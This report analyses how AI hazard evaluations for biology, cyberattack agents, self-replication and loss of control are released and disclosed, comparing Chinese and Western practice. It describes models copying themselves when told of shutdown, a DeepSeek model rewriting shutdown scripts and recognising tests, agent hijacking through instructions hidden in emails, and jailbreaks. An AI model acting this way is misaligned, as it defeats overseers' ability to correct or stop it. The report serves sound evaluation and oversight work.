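Evaluators who rely on public question sets get less information from their tests. By July 2025, WMDP's multiple-choice biology test had become too easy to distinguish between the models in the Shanghai report. The best model, o4-mini, scored 87.7%, against an expert baseline of 60.5%. The report's text gives a small Qwen model's 73.5% as its example of a low score, but its table has a lower one, 71.6% for Llama-3.1-8b, a model that runs on a good laptop. The chemistry test had also become too easy, with scores from 53.2% to 79.4% against an expert baseline of 43.3%.

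The same report's BioLP-Bench results are a good check on how much those passes mean. Llama-3.1-8b, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini all scored higher than the experts on WMDP, with DeepSeek-V3 only three points below o4-mini. On BioLP-Bench, however, o4-mini found 45.1% of the planted mistakes, DeepSeek-V3 found 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8b found 2.3%. These results suggest that DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8b would be close to useless to someone with a failed experiment.

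The question format contributed a lot to why WMDP stopped being useful. Publication alone can't explain it, because BioLP-Bench is public too. WMDP questions are multiple choice with one right answer, while BioLP-Bench asks the model to find and describe the mistake. Guessing scores 25% on average when one of four options is right, but below 7% when any combination of them may be right, because there are then 15 possible answers. Meta used both kinds of multiple-choice question in its set on laboratory work, and the four models it tested scored 31 to 41 points lower when several answers could be correct.

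Chen and colleagues conclude from the WMDP scores that anyone with a model can now easily obtain hazardous knowledge. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they note that GPT-4 had already answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly. Yet earlier studies of a range of models found no significant uplift, meaning that people with a model did not do significantly better on hazardous tasks than people with only the internet. Passing WMDP shows that a model has broad knowledge, but multiple-choice tests are a poor way to find out whether it would help anyone build a weapon.

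Contamination makes results on public question sets even harder to interpret, because it can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the type of question. If WMDP's answers have entered a model's training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is. If a developer has trained a model on SOSBench's 3,000 requests, the model may refuse those but answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is. The second error is worse because people are less likely to investigate a reassuring result. Developers also have a legitimate reason to train on such requests, since Jiang and colleagues offer safety benchmarks partly as material for improving models. Feng and colleagues tried to limit contamination by having a model reword the questions they borrowed and reorder the options. This helps more against memorised wording than against memorised facts.

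### What private sets add, and who can run them

Meta ran public and private tests on the same four models, so its report shows what an evaluator with only the public tests would miss. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its expert scores for the two public tests are the ones Chen and colleagues cite.

| | WMDP biology (public) | BioLP-Bench (public) | VCT, text only (gated) | Human pathogens test (gated) | Meta's protocol set (withheld) |
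|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 38.4 | 22.0 | 31.0 | none given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 15.9 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 25.0 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 12.5 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 51.0 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 43.6 |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead on VCT. The exact gap is uncertain because VCT has only 101 questions, which gives each model's score a margin of error of around eight points either way. However, gpt-oss-120b is also ahead on the human pathogens test and on BioLP-Bench. An evaluator using only WMDP would have rated the two models equally risky, which would probably have been wrong.

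Private sets do not solve every problem, though. All four models also beat the experts on VCT and on the human pathogens test, although CWM does so only narrowly. An alarm triggered whenever a model beats the experts would have gone off for all four, as it does with WMDP. VCT is more useful because even the best of these models gets most of it wrong, which leaves room to tell stronger models apart. Meta's protocol set, from the most closely guarded tier, hardly separates the four, and without an expert score, a result of 50% is hard to interpret.

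The private tests did not change Meta's decision either. Meta released CWM on the grounds that it added no risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. CWM came last on WMDP and on all three private tests in the table. Public tests may be enough for a model that is clearly behind its rivals. Evaluators need private tests most for leading models, such as those in Shanghai AI Laboratory's report.

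Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. They had no access to "more hazardous private datasets" such as VCT and ran no uplift studies, so they used public benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world risk. This is partly why their conclusion on biology is so tentative.

The known users of VCT are Western. The Future of Life Institute's disclosure table lists the test or its virology questions for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Meta is a fourth user, and Google DeepMind used a related set of virology questions from SecureBio. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the table's entries on biological and chemical testing read "Not Mentioned". This doesn't show that SecureBio turns Chinese applicants away. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they asked for VCT, and a company that discloses no biology tests may still have run some. The list of users supports only the narrower conclusion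 that readers of Western safety reports can see VCT scores for several leading models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory had to do without them.

Alibaba made the weights of Qwen3-Coder public, so Meta, an American competitor, could run VCT on the model without asking anyone. Meta reported a score of 25.7%, slightly above the experts' 22%. A state-backed Chinese laboratory without access to VCT couldn't have checked that figure, even though the model is Chinese.

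Chinese groups can respond by writing new questions, and Tong and colleagues criticise the field for relying too much on data derived from older benchmarks. A new set of refusal requests would be fairly inexpensive to produce and could be published openly. It wouldn't replace VCT, however, because it would measure a model's willingness to answer rather than its practical skill. To measure that skill, a Chinese laboratory would need its own virologists to write troubleshooting questions, and its answer key would be as sensitive as SecureBio's.

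The laboratory could also get a score without seeing the questions. SecureBio, acting as an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. It could test any open-weight Chinese model the same way and send the laboratory the results while keeping the answer key private. The laboratory would have to trust a grading process it couldn't inspect, and SecureBio would have to be willing to work with an institution tied to the Chinese state.

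## Releasing attack code, test environments and agent experiments

To test whether a model can hack, evaluators set up computers with real security flaws and join some of them into a practice network. They then connect the model to an *agent*, a program that runs the model's commands on a machine and sends back the results. Someone who downloads an attack agent can run it without the laboratory work that using a biology answer key still requires.

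### PACEbench and its 32 tasks

The main Chinese example is PACEbench, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. They work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A later version of PACEbench supplied the cyberattack scenarios for version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk report.

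The team took the flaws from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They hid a "flag" on each target, a string of characters that changes with every run, and a model has to hand in the flag to prove that it broke in. Many models made up flags instead, and the checking program rejected them. There are four types of task:

- *Single* (17 tasks): one machine with one known flaw.
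- *Blended* (7 tasks): several programs at once. In two of these tasks, some of the programs are fully patched, and the model has to work out which ones are worth attacking.
- *Chained* (5 tasks): the model has to break into one machine to reach the next.
- *Defended* (3 tasks): a known flaw behind an up-to-date web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic.

The paper gives human pass rates for 15 of the 17 single tasks, ranging from 30.3% to 86.5%. It took them in September 2025 from Chunqiu Yunjing, a Chinese website where people practise hacking. These rates are a looser standard than an expert baseline because they cover anyone who tried the task on the site.

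Each model had five attempts at each task. The total score gives the single and defended tasks a weight of 0.2 each, and the blended and chained tasks 0.3 each. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first:

0.2 × 0.412 + 0.3 × 0.263 + 0.3 × 0.267 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.241

The team's formula counts whole tasks, but the team must have counted flags, because 0.263 is 5/19, not a fraction of seven, and the seven blended tasks contain 19 vulnerable programs. By the same check, the 0.316 given for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the chained tasks must be a mistake, since those tasks contain 15 flags and no whole number of flags out of 15 gives that score. With that figure, its total would be 0.244, ahead of Claude, instead of the published 0.185. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and a third-party summary of that version, *PACEbench* (2026), gives consistent figures of 0.067 for the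 chained tasks and 0.154 in total, which leave Claude in first place.

Liu, Huang and colleagues give an example that doesn't support their conclusion that harmless programs among the targets make models much worse at finding the vulnerable ones. Several models could exploit the example's flaw on its own, but none could exploit it in one of the blended tasks. According to their own list, that task contains three vulnerable programs and no harmless ones, so the models must have failed for some other reason.

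The authors mainly conclude that models did not yet pose a general cyberattack threat. They tested mostly cheaper models to save money, and they treat DeepSeek-R1's score of zero as an outlier caused by either an unreliable connection or the model's safeguards. Their conclusion also became outdated quickly. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) cites evaluations by national AI security institutes in which the length of cyber task that leading models can reliably finish was doubling about every four months at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in a year.

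### What people can download

The October paper links to a project website. The summary of the conference version also lists a GitHub repository and marks the code as available, but doesn't specify whether the code includes the environments, the agent or both. For now, the environments and the agent both count as "described as released".

Much of the benchmark is easy to rebuild without the repository. Liu, Huang and colleagues list the CVE number of every flaw in the single, blended and chained tasks and name their sources, including Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable set-ups. The chained tasks would take more work, because the team modified the software by hand to force a particular order of attack, and the paper describes the intended route through only one of the five. The repository therefore matters most for the chained tasks and the agent.

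The October paper has no ethics statement. In a paragraph on dual use (the same tool can serve attackers and defenders), the authors argue that researchers should use such agents to find and fix flaws. In an appendix, they note that some OpenAI models occasionally refused the hacking tasks and most other companies' models did not, and they urge AI companies to strengthen their safeguards. They don't explain in either place what they decided to release or hold back.

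Fudan University has since described a larger release, *AgentCyberRange* (2026). It includes 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, eight practice networks with a total of 156 machines, and software for running the tests and checking the results. The team says the project's purpose is openness, because outside researchers have had few realistic networks on which to repeat each other's work. The GitHub repository holds only part of the web-attack set and the complete set is on Hugging Face, so an auditor who checked only GitHub would underestimate the release.

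### Known flaws and new ones

Publishing a test built on known flaws does limited harm. The newest flaws in PACEbench have CVE numbers from 2024, so by October 2025 software makers had had time to issue fixes, and attackers had had just as long to study them. Unpatched machines are still at risk, but another practice target adds little to that risk because Vulhub already offers similar ones.

Publishing a new flaw may alert attackers to it before anyone can defend against it. Researchers usually report the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, wait for a fix and then publish. China has its own rules on disclosing vulnerabilities.

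A test built entirely on known flaws can still reveal a new one. The firewalls in PACEbench's defended tasks are current versions of real products with no publicly known weaknesses, so a model that gets through has probably found a new way past them. No model got through in October 2025, but three have since, if the table in version 1.5 of the risk report is right and the text is wrong. In that case, the laboratory's logs may contain a method that works against real websites, and it should tell the firewall's developers before sharing those logs with anyone else. Western benchmarks can have the same problem. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present their benchmark, *CyberGym*, partly as a platform for "creating direct, real-world security impact".

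The label "zero-day" can mislead an auditor. It normally means a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* explains that in CVE-Bench, an American benchmark, it only means that the testers don't tell the model about the flaw, which is already in the public catalogue. AgentCyberRange's web-attack set also includes flaws labelled "zero-day". Before calling that release safe or reckless, an auditor needs to find out which meaning applies and, if the flaws were new, whether the software's makers had fixed them before the upload.

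### Open and private tests in the West

CVE-Bench, from a group at the University of Illinois, is the closest Western counterpart to PACEbench. According to SourcePulse's *cve-bench*, it has 40 tasks built on known critical flaws, and the US AI Safety Institute contributed to it. A copy of the repository, *CVE-Bench*, contains the set-up files and the vulnerable versions of the software, so the targets are public. The team withholds its reference exploits, the working solutions that show each task can be done. Steel.dev gives contamination as the reason, but withholding them also keeps 40 tested attacks from the public.

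Cybench is open too, and its targets are safer still. Its tasks are modelled on hacking contests, whose organisers usually plant flaws in programs written for the contest, so a solution seldom works elsewhere. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a repository that repackages Cybench with two similar collections and repairs faulty tasks. The repository also offers EnIGMA+, an agent that can run hundreds of these challenges in hours. Western academics therefore release attack agents as well as targets.

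Inspect, open software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), carries the least risk of these releases. It runs models through tasks in a consistent way, but users supply the tasks. American and Chinese hazard evaluations have both used it, including CVE-Bench and Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology and chemistry tests. UK AISI also builds its own targets, and has tested seven models on two custom-built practice networks, according to its page *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*.

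Private companies also run such tests. In October 2026, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the results don't show exactly how far apart the two models are.

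The GLM-5.3 result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because it reports success "at least once". A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt has a 41% chance of completing a scenario at least once in five attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. AsiaOne's account doesn't give the number of attempts. It describes in general terms what the model did, such as moving between machines, and doesn't mention any release of the scenarios or logs, which the audit therefore lists as "not found".

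| Test | Made by | What the model attacks | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACEbench | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | 32 tasks built on known flaws | Described as released |
| AgentCyberRange | Fudan University | 110 flaws in web applications, plus 8 practice networks | Described as released |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois group | 40 critical known flaws | Targets open, reference exploits withheld |
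| Cybench | Academic researchers | Contest-style tasks | Open |
| Multi-stage scenarios | Irregular | 13 scenarios for GLM-5.3 | Results reported, scenarios not found |

### Why an agent may be riskier than its targets

A vulnerability is "not yet an attack", as the benchmark paper *ExploitGym* puts it, because somebody still has to turn the flaw into a break-in. People who download a list of targets have to do that work themselves, but an agent with a capable model does it for them, and they can also use it on machines outside the benchmark.

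PACEbench offers some evidence of how much an agent can improve a model's results. Its agent, PACEagent, splits an attack into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation, and can use professional security tools. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in PACEagent and in CAI, an open agent from another group. They report that PACEagent's total score was 65.2% higher and that it used 28% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The gaps they give for each type of task imply that the total was closer to 85% higher. Both runs used the same model, so the improvement came from the software around it.

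The risk from a released target also falls over time, as people update their machines and the known flaw becomes less useful to attackers, while the risk from a released agent grows because its user can replace the old model with a better one. When Liu, Huang and colleagues tested PACEagent, the best open-weight model scored 0.024, so the agent would have been little help to anyone who wanted to avoid using a company's monitored service. A year later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The US standards agency NIST estimated that it was only about four months behind the leading American models in cybersecurity. An agent released in 2025 could run on GLM-5.3 today, and its developers cannot recall the copies.

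There are also good arguments for releasing PACEagent. CAI was already public, so releasing PACEagent would add only its advantage over CAI. That advantage may shrink with stronger models, which need less help planning an attack, though Liu, Huang and colleagues compared the two agents using only one model. Security professionals also need such tools to test their own networks. The most useful figure for a release decision would be how much a new agent improves on existing public agents when all of them run the best open-weight model available. Nobody seems to have published that figure for PACEagent.

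The evaluations covered so far follow no common practice in releasing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Shanghai AI Laboratory showed a few examples, SparkShieldLab restricts access to its prompts, and it is unclear whether Tong and colleagues uploaded theirs. AsiaOne reports Anthropic's finding that relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, but doesn't describe the techniques. Four cases are too few to show a difference between countries. The risk of releasing a jailbreak depends more on the type of model than on the country. A company can block a published jailbreak on a model it hosts, but it can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Success rates and broad categories are therefore safer to release than the prompts, and a program that keeps generating new prompts is riskier to release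 than a fixed list.

### Fudan's self-replication trials

Self-replication experiments use similar agents, but much of what the model does in them is ordinary system administration. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University reported the best-known Chinese trials in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They counted a trial as a success if the model and its agent, without human help, started a separate copy of themselves that worked the same way and kept running. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten, and neither model refused in any trial.

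Ten trials per model are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The results still show that both models could do the task.

How alarming this is depends on the task, in which the model worked in a folder that already held its own weights (its trained parameters), the agent's code and scripts for starting everything. The model had to work out what the files were for, deal with errors and get a second copy running on the same machine. In the team's first experiments, the AI system had copied itself from one machine to another on a local network, but the team ran the repeated trials on a single isolated machine because of the security implications.

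Pan and colleagues printed the complete log of one successful Qwen trial, with only file paths masked. The release was low-risk, because the log shows how to start a second copy of some software and contains no break-in. Readers can also see in the log that the agent's messages to the model include the reminder "NEVER give up until you finish the task!!!", which Pan and colleagues don't mention in their account of the method. They praise the model for not giving up when commands failed, but some of that persistence may have come from the reminder. They also write that they changed only the planning and reasoning steps of the agents that OpenAI and Google had used. OpenAI and Google may have used similar reminders, but outsiders can't check this without the details of their agents.

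In one demonstration, the team added a few lines that told the model to copy itself when someone tried to shut it down. They say the shutdown signal was SIGKILL, which a Linux program cannot intercept. The code could also show whether they named the wrong signal or the set-up differed from their description.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (March 2025) extended the work to 32 models, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In this harder task, the model had to log in to obtain a second virtual machine, move its weights and code there, install software the team had deliberately left out, and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

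The March paper is also inconsistent. Its discussion gives the number of successful systems as nine instead of eleven. The paper also describes Qwen2.5-72B as having the highest success rate, but attributes the top score of 70% to two other models. A table of successes for each model would resolve both discrepancies.

The same paper includes a test of copying "without explicit instructions". The team told Qwen2.5-72B that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version of the system, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade. The model copied itself to another machine. The authors interpret this as a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators, but the model may just have been following the instruction to keep the system running. They don't report how many times they ran this test, so readers can't tell whether the result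 was typical or rare.

### What the Fudan papers let others check

In the March paper, Pan and colleagues write that they "implement and release" their agent. They describe its parts and files, the hardware and the time limits, and list the steps a person would take to copy the system by hand. Another group could build a similar test from this description. This report classes the agent's code as "described as released".

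Pan and colleagues also criticise OpenAI and Google DeepMind for publishing too little about their agents. Both companies had found that their own models could complete few of the tasks involved in self-replication. The criticism is fair, because a badly designed agent will make a model look safer than it is, and outsiders can't discover the problem from a score.

But Pan and colleagues overstate the similarity when they claim to have followed the same evaluation protocol. One of OpenAI's tasks was to write a server that checked users' identities through the Bitcoin network, and Google DeepMind asked its models to install a different model on Google's cloud service. The Fudan models copied their own files, with start-up scripts provided and the login details in their instructions. They may have done better because their agent was better or because their task was easier. Running them on OpenAI's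 tasks with OpenAI's agent would help to separate the two explanations, but, as Pan and colleagues complain, OpenAI hasn't released the details this would require.

*RepliBench*, UK AISI's benchmark for the same hazard, gives a less alarming result. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups and divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, copying them onto new computers and staying there for a long time. The five leading models UK AISI tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they completed many of the parts and were improving rapidly. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would last.

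These findings are compatible with Fudan's. Pan and colleagues gave their models the weights and a computer to copy them to, and they explicitly treat obtaining resources as a separate ability. Their trials show that a model which already has these resources can copy itself, while RepliBench suggests that obtaining them was still hard. A reader who saw only the Fudan title, with its "red line", would probably assume that models could both obtain the resources and copy themselves.

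RepliBench's logs could also be much more hazardous than the one Fudan printed. Some models wrote programs that spread by themselves and extracted model weights from systems with simple security. A full log of either would contain a working example that an attacker could use. A complete log of a successful run can therefore be safe to publish for one self-replication test and dangerous for another.

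Later researchers have mostly designed new tests instead of repeating the Fudan trials. *SOCK* (2025) uses five command-line tasks and rates models separately on copying themselves and on persisting. Shanghai AI Laboratory also ran self-replication tests for its risk report. Neither study shows whether another group would get nine successes in ten with Qwen2.5-72B on Fudan's original task. Both the model and the log are public, so anyone with enough graphics processors could run this experiment at little expense.

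Security researchers have raised a broader objection to a more recent self-replication experiment, according to the website Live in the Future. They point out that real organisations divide up their networks, require cryptographic keys for access and guard machines with expensive processors especially closely. The objection applies even more strongly to the Fudan trials, because the models there didn't have to break into anything.

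## Publishing test results for named companies' models

Fudan's researchers published self-replication results for Alibaba's Qwen models by name, without needing Alibaba's agreement. More recently, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models for early signs of loss of control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and the research groups are concentrated at universities. The companies that build the models publish much less about them.

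### The count of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, measured how often nine Chinese companies publish safety test results for their models. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The figures below come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

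| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The same, available at or before launch (part of the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither of these | 13 | 1.5% |

China Economic Review doesn't explain the 13 models. By elimination, the researchers must have found some safety disclosure for them but no result they could match to any one of them. For example, a company might have described its testing without giving numbers, or given one score for a whole family of models.

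Of the 31 matched results, 22 were published after launch. Thorbecke writes that 3.6% of the releases were "accompanied by" a safety report, but this overstates the share, since only 1.1% had any result on launch day. A late result is still useful to someone choosing between models, but it comes too late for the developer of an open-weight model to withhold the weights.

The total of 857 averages about 95 releases per company, or roughly 17 a year. No company launches 17 flagship models a year, so the count must include many minor releases, such as smaller sizes, updates and specialised versions. Suppose a company releases a model in six sizes and publishes hazard tests only for the largest. If each size counts as a release, the company has published tests for only one release in six, even though it tested the model most likely to be dangerous. The count also gives a model from 2026 the same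 weight as one from 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published hazard evaluations.

Both of these effects make the companies look worse. Counting any "safety result", a broader category than hazard evaluations, probably makes them look better. A test for offensive language could presumably qualify, so the number of releases with a published test for help with biological weapons may be well below 31. Nobody seems to have calculated a more useful figure, the share of each company's flagship models from the past year that had a published hazard evaluation at launch.

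Companies could have privately tested some of the 813 models released without published test results, as DeepSeek reportedly did, so the count doesn't show how many models went untested. The main problem with not publishing results is that outsiders can't tell a company that tested carefully from one that didn't test at all.

Several companies have changed their practice since the count ended. Thorbecke lists five:

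- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its model Hy4 with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.AI ran security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

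Only the first two items are about publishing test results. The other three are safety measures, possibly good ones, but a reader can't tell from them how dangerous the models were.

Tencent's card also shows that "at launch" can be ambiguous. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The card was late if launch means the announcement, but it may have been on time if launch means the day the weights became public. The release of the weights is the better date to use, because until then Tencent could still have decided not to release them.

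### What Western companies leave out

There seems to be no Western count that uses the same rules, so the 3.6% can't be compared directly with a Western figure. Such a figure would not necessarily be close to 100%. Google, Microsoft and Meta also release many small models, and they too would score poorly if a count treated each small model like a flagship.

The two groups differ more clearly in which layers they publish. For their leading models, the big American developers usually issue a system card that names the model, gives hazard scores and describes the tests. They withhold most of the lower layers, as Meta did with its own protocol questions for Code World Model. Most of the Chinese releases in SemiAnalysis's count omit even the first layer, the results, while Chinese academics often release several layers at once.

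Withholding an answer key or a working exploit can be sensible. But the company decides what is too hazardous to publish, and readers cannot tell whether it left something out for safety or to avoid embarrassment. Companies could easily reduce this doubt by marking each omission and naming the kind of material removed. A note such as "working exploit removed" would not help an attacker, and it would let readers consider whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion.

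Western companies also get poor marks from outside reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades AI developers on their safety practices, using evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025. Its reviewers concluded that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry was "far behind on basic transparency". These findings can't be combined with the SemiAnalysis count to rank countries, because the index grades companies while SemiAnalysis counts individual releases. One thorough system card can improve a company's standing in the index, but it covers only one of dozens of releases in the count.

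### State-affiliated tests and anonymous results

Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing the companies' models themselves. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models and published the full results for the first time in November 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, nine of the models were Alibaba's, four were Z.AI's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

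Readers know which companies CAICT tested and how many models got each rating, but they can't tell from this tally alone which two of the 15 models were rated high-risk. Anonymous results like these are decent evidence about Chinese coding models as a group, but they are nearly useless to a business choosing one of the 15.

AI Safety in China reports that, across the models as a group, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts when they described a program and the model wrote it. When testers used more advanced prompts to get past the safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40% of the requests. The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

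Scores have to be published with the method used, as another CAICT figure shows. CAICT found that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any modification. AI Safety in China's summary doesn't make clear whether that means 9.5% of all attempts or 9.5% of the working attack code, which would be about 3% of all attempts (0.327 × 0.095).

CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. It didn't name the model or give the starting rate, so the rate could have tripled from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. But CAICT did name DeepSeek-R1 in a joint test with the company Ant Group, reporting that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

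It is unclear why CAICT names so few models. It didn't need permission to test the 15 coding models, because they were open-source. But its other tests depend on companies volunteering, and a company might not volunteer again if CAICT publicly listed its model as high-risk. If CAICT names only the models that earn certificates, readers can't tell whether a model without one failed or was never entered.

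Only some information about CAICT's test questions appears to be public. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* points readers to details of the test questions and participating developers from the first round, in April 2024. For the coding tests, neither newsletter mentions a downloadable file of prompts, so an audit would list them as "not found". Withholding those prompts would be reasonable, because they produced working attack code about a third of the time on models that anyone can still run. CAICT could publish the number and type of prompts without that risk.

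The tests CAICT announced for June and July 2026 cover coding models again, along with AI agents, smartphones and development platforms. CAICT's choice of subjects also limits what the public can learn about severe hazards. In the November 2025 report, CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intent. AI Safety in China was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

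In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the same ministry leads, invited companies and experts to help build a second ministry-backed benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and score models on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing (feeding a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks). Jailbreaks are among its targets. None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons, cyberattack or self-replication, though some of the 31 risks could be.

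Chen's article leaves open whether the centre will name models or publish questions. Building the benchmark with companies makes it harder to decide whether to publish the questions. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, so their help should improve the test. But a developer that helps write the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or not. The centre could guard against this by keeping a separate set of questions that no participating company has seen.

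The US government names the models it tests, including Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 and chose its benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick tests to suit a conclusion. DeepSeek's technical report had shown V4 competing with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a set of abstract puzzles that is only partly public, a software engineering test that CAISI held out, and a set of hacking challenges.

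Contamination could explain part of that gap, because DeepSeek's training data is less likely to contain questions that nobody has published. DeepSeek may also have reported the benchmarks on which V4 did well, or the unreported tests may have been harder for it. All three explanations apply to any company that reports on its own models, including American companies.

CAISI also tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. They used a separate set of examples to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, task and hiding place, then measured how often the chosen attacks worked. Z.AI had reported no results of its own for this kind of test, so readers got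 a result for its model from a foreign government instead.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI does something similar from inside China. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched in 2025, covering 15 Chinese and Western developers in four areas: cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index.

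The platform names models and companies even when the results are unfavorable. In 2025 Concordia reported that the risk index had risen steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology and for xAI's Grok models in loss of control, while OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Readers therefore had a biological result for Tencent's models about a year before the company published its system card for Hy4, though there is no evidence that Concordia's finding prompted the card.

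Concordia can publish results for named companies' models without the developers' cooperation because it relies heavily on public test questions, though these have weaknesses. An assessment that a developer pays for can be more thorough, but the payment raises other doubts.

### The DeepSeek assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, and Concordia published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* on 26 November 2026. Concordia says in the report that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

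The tests cover cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia ran the model with and without additional guardrails outside the model, such as filters on requests and replies. It compared the results with those of Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the tested model's April predecessor.

Overall, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, including ones on laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

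In the shutdown tests, DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts in ways that would have kept it running. It did this in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Because the model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the guardrails, and the 40% figure applies to those copies.

Concordia AI's summary doesn't give the number of cases behind the two percentages, so readers can't tell how precise they are. If there were 25 cases in each condition, the model rewrote the scripts in ten cases in one condition and three in the other. The true rates could then plausibly be 23–59% and 4–30%, ranges that overlap. With 250 cases in each condition, the ranges would narrow to 34–46% and 9–17%, and the benefit of the guardrails would be beyond reasonable doubt.

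Concordia AI also warns that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, both on the shutdown tests and on another set about misbehaving agents. This matters more than the sample size. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaves better when observed, or too high if it treats the test as a puzzle to win and rewrites scripts that it would leave alone in real use.

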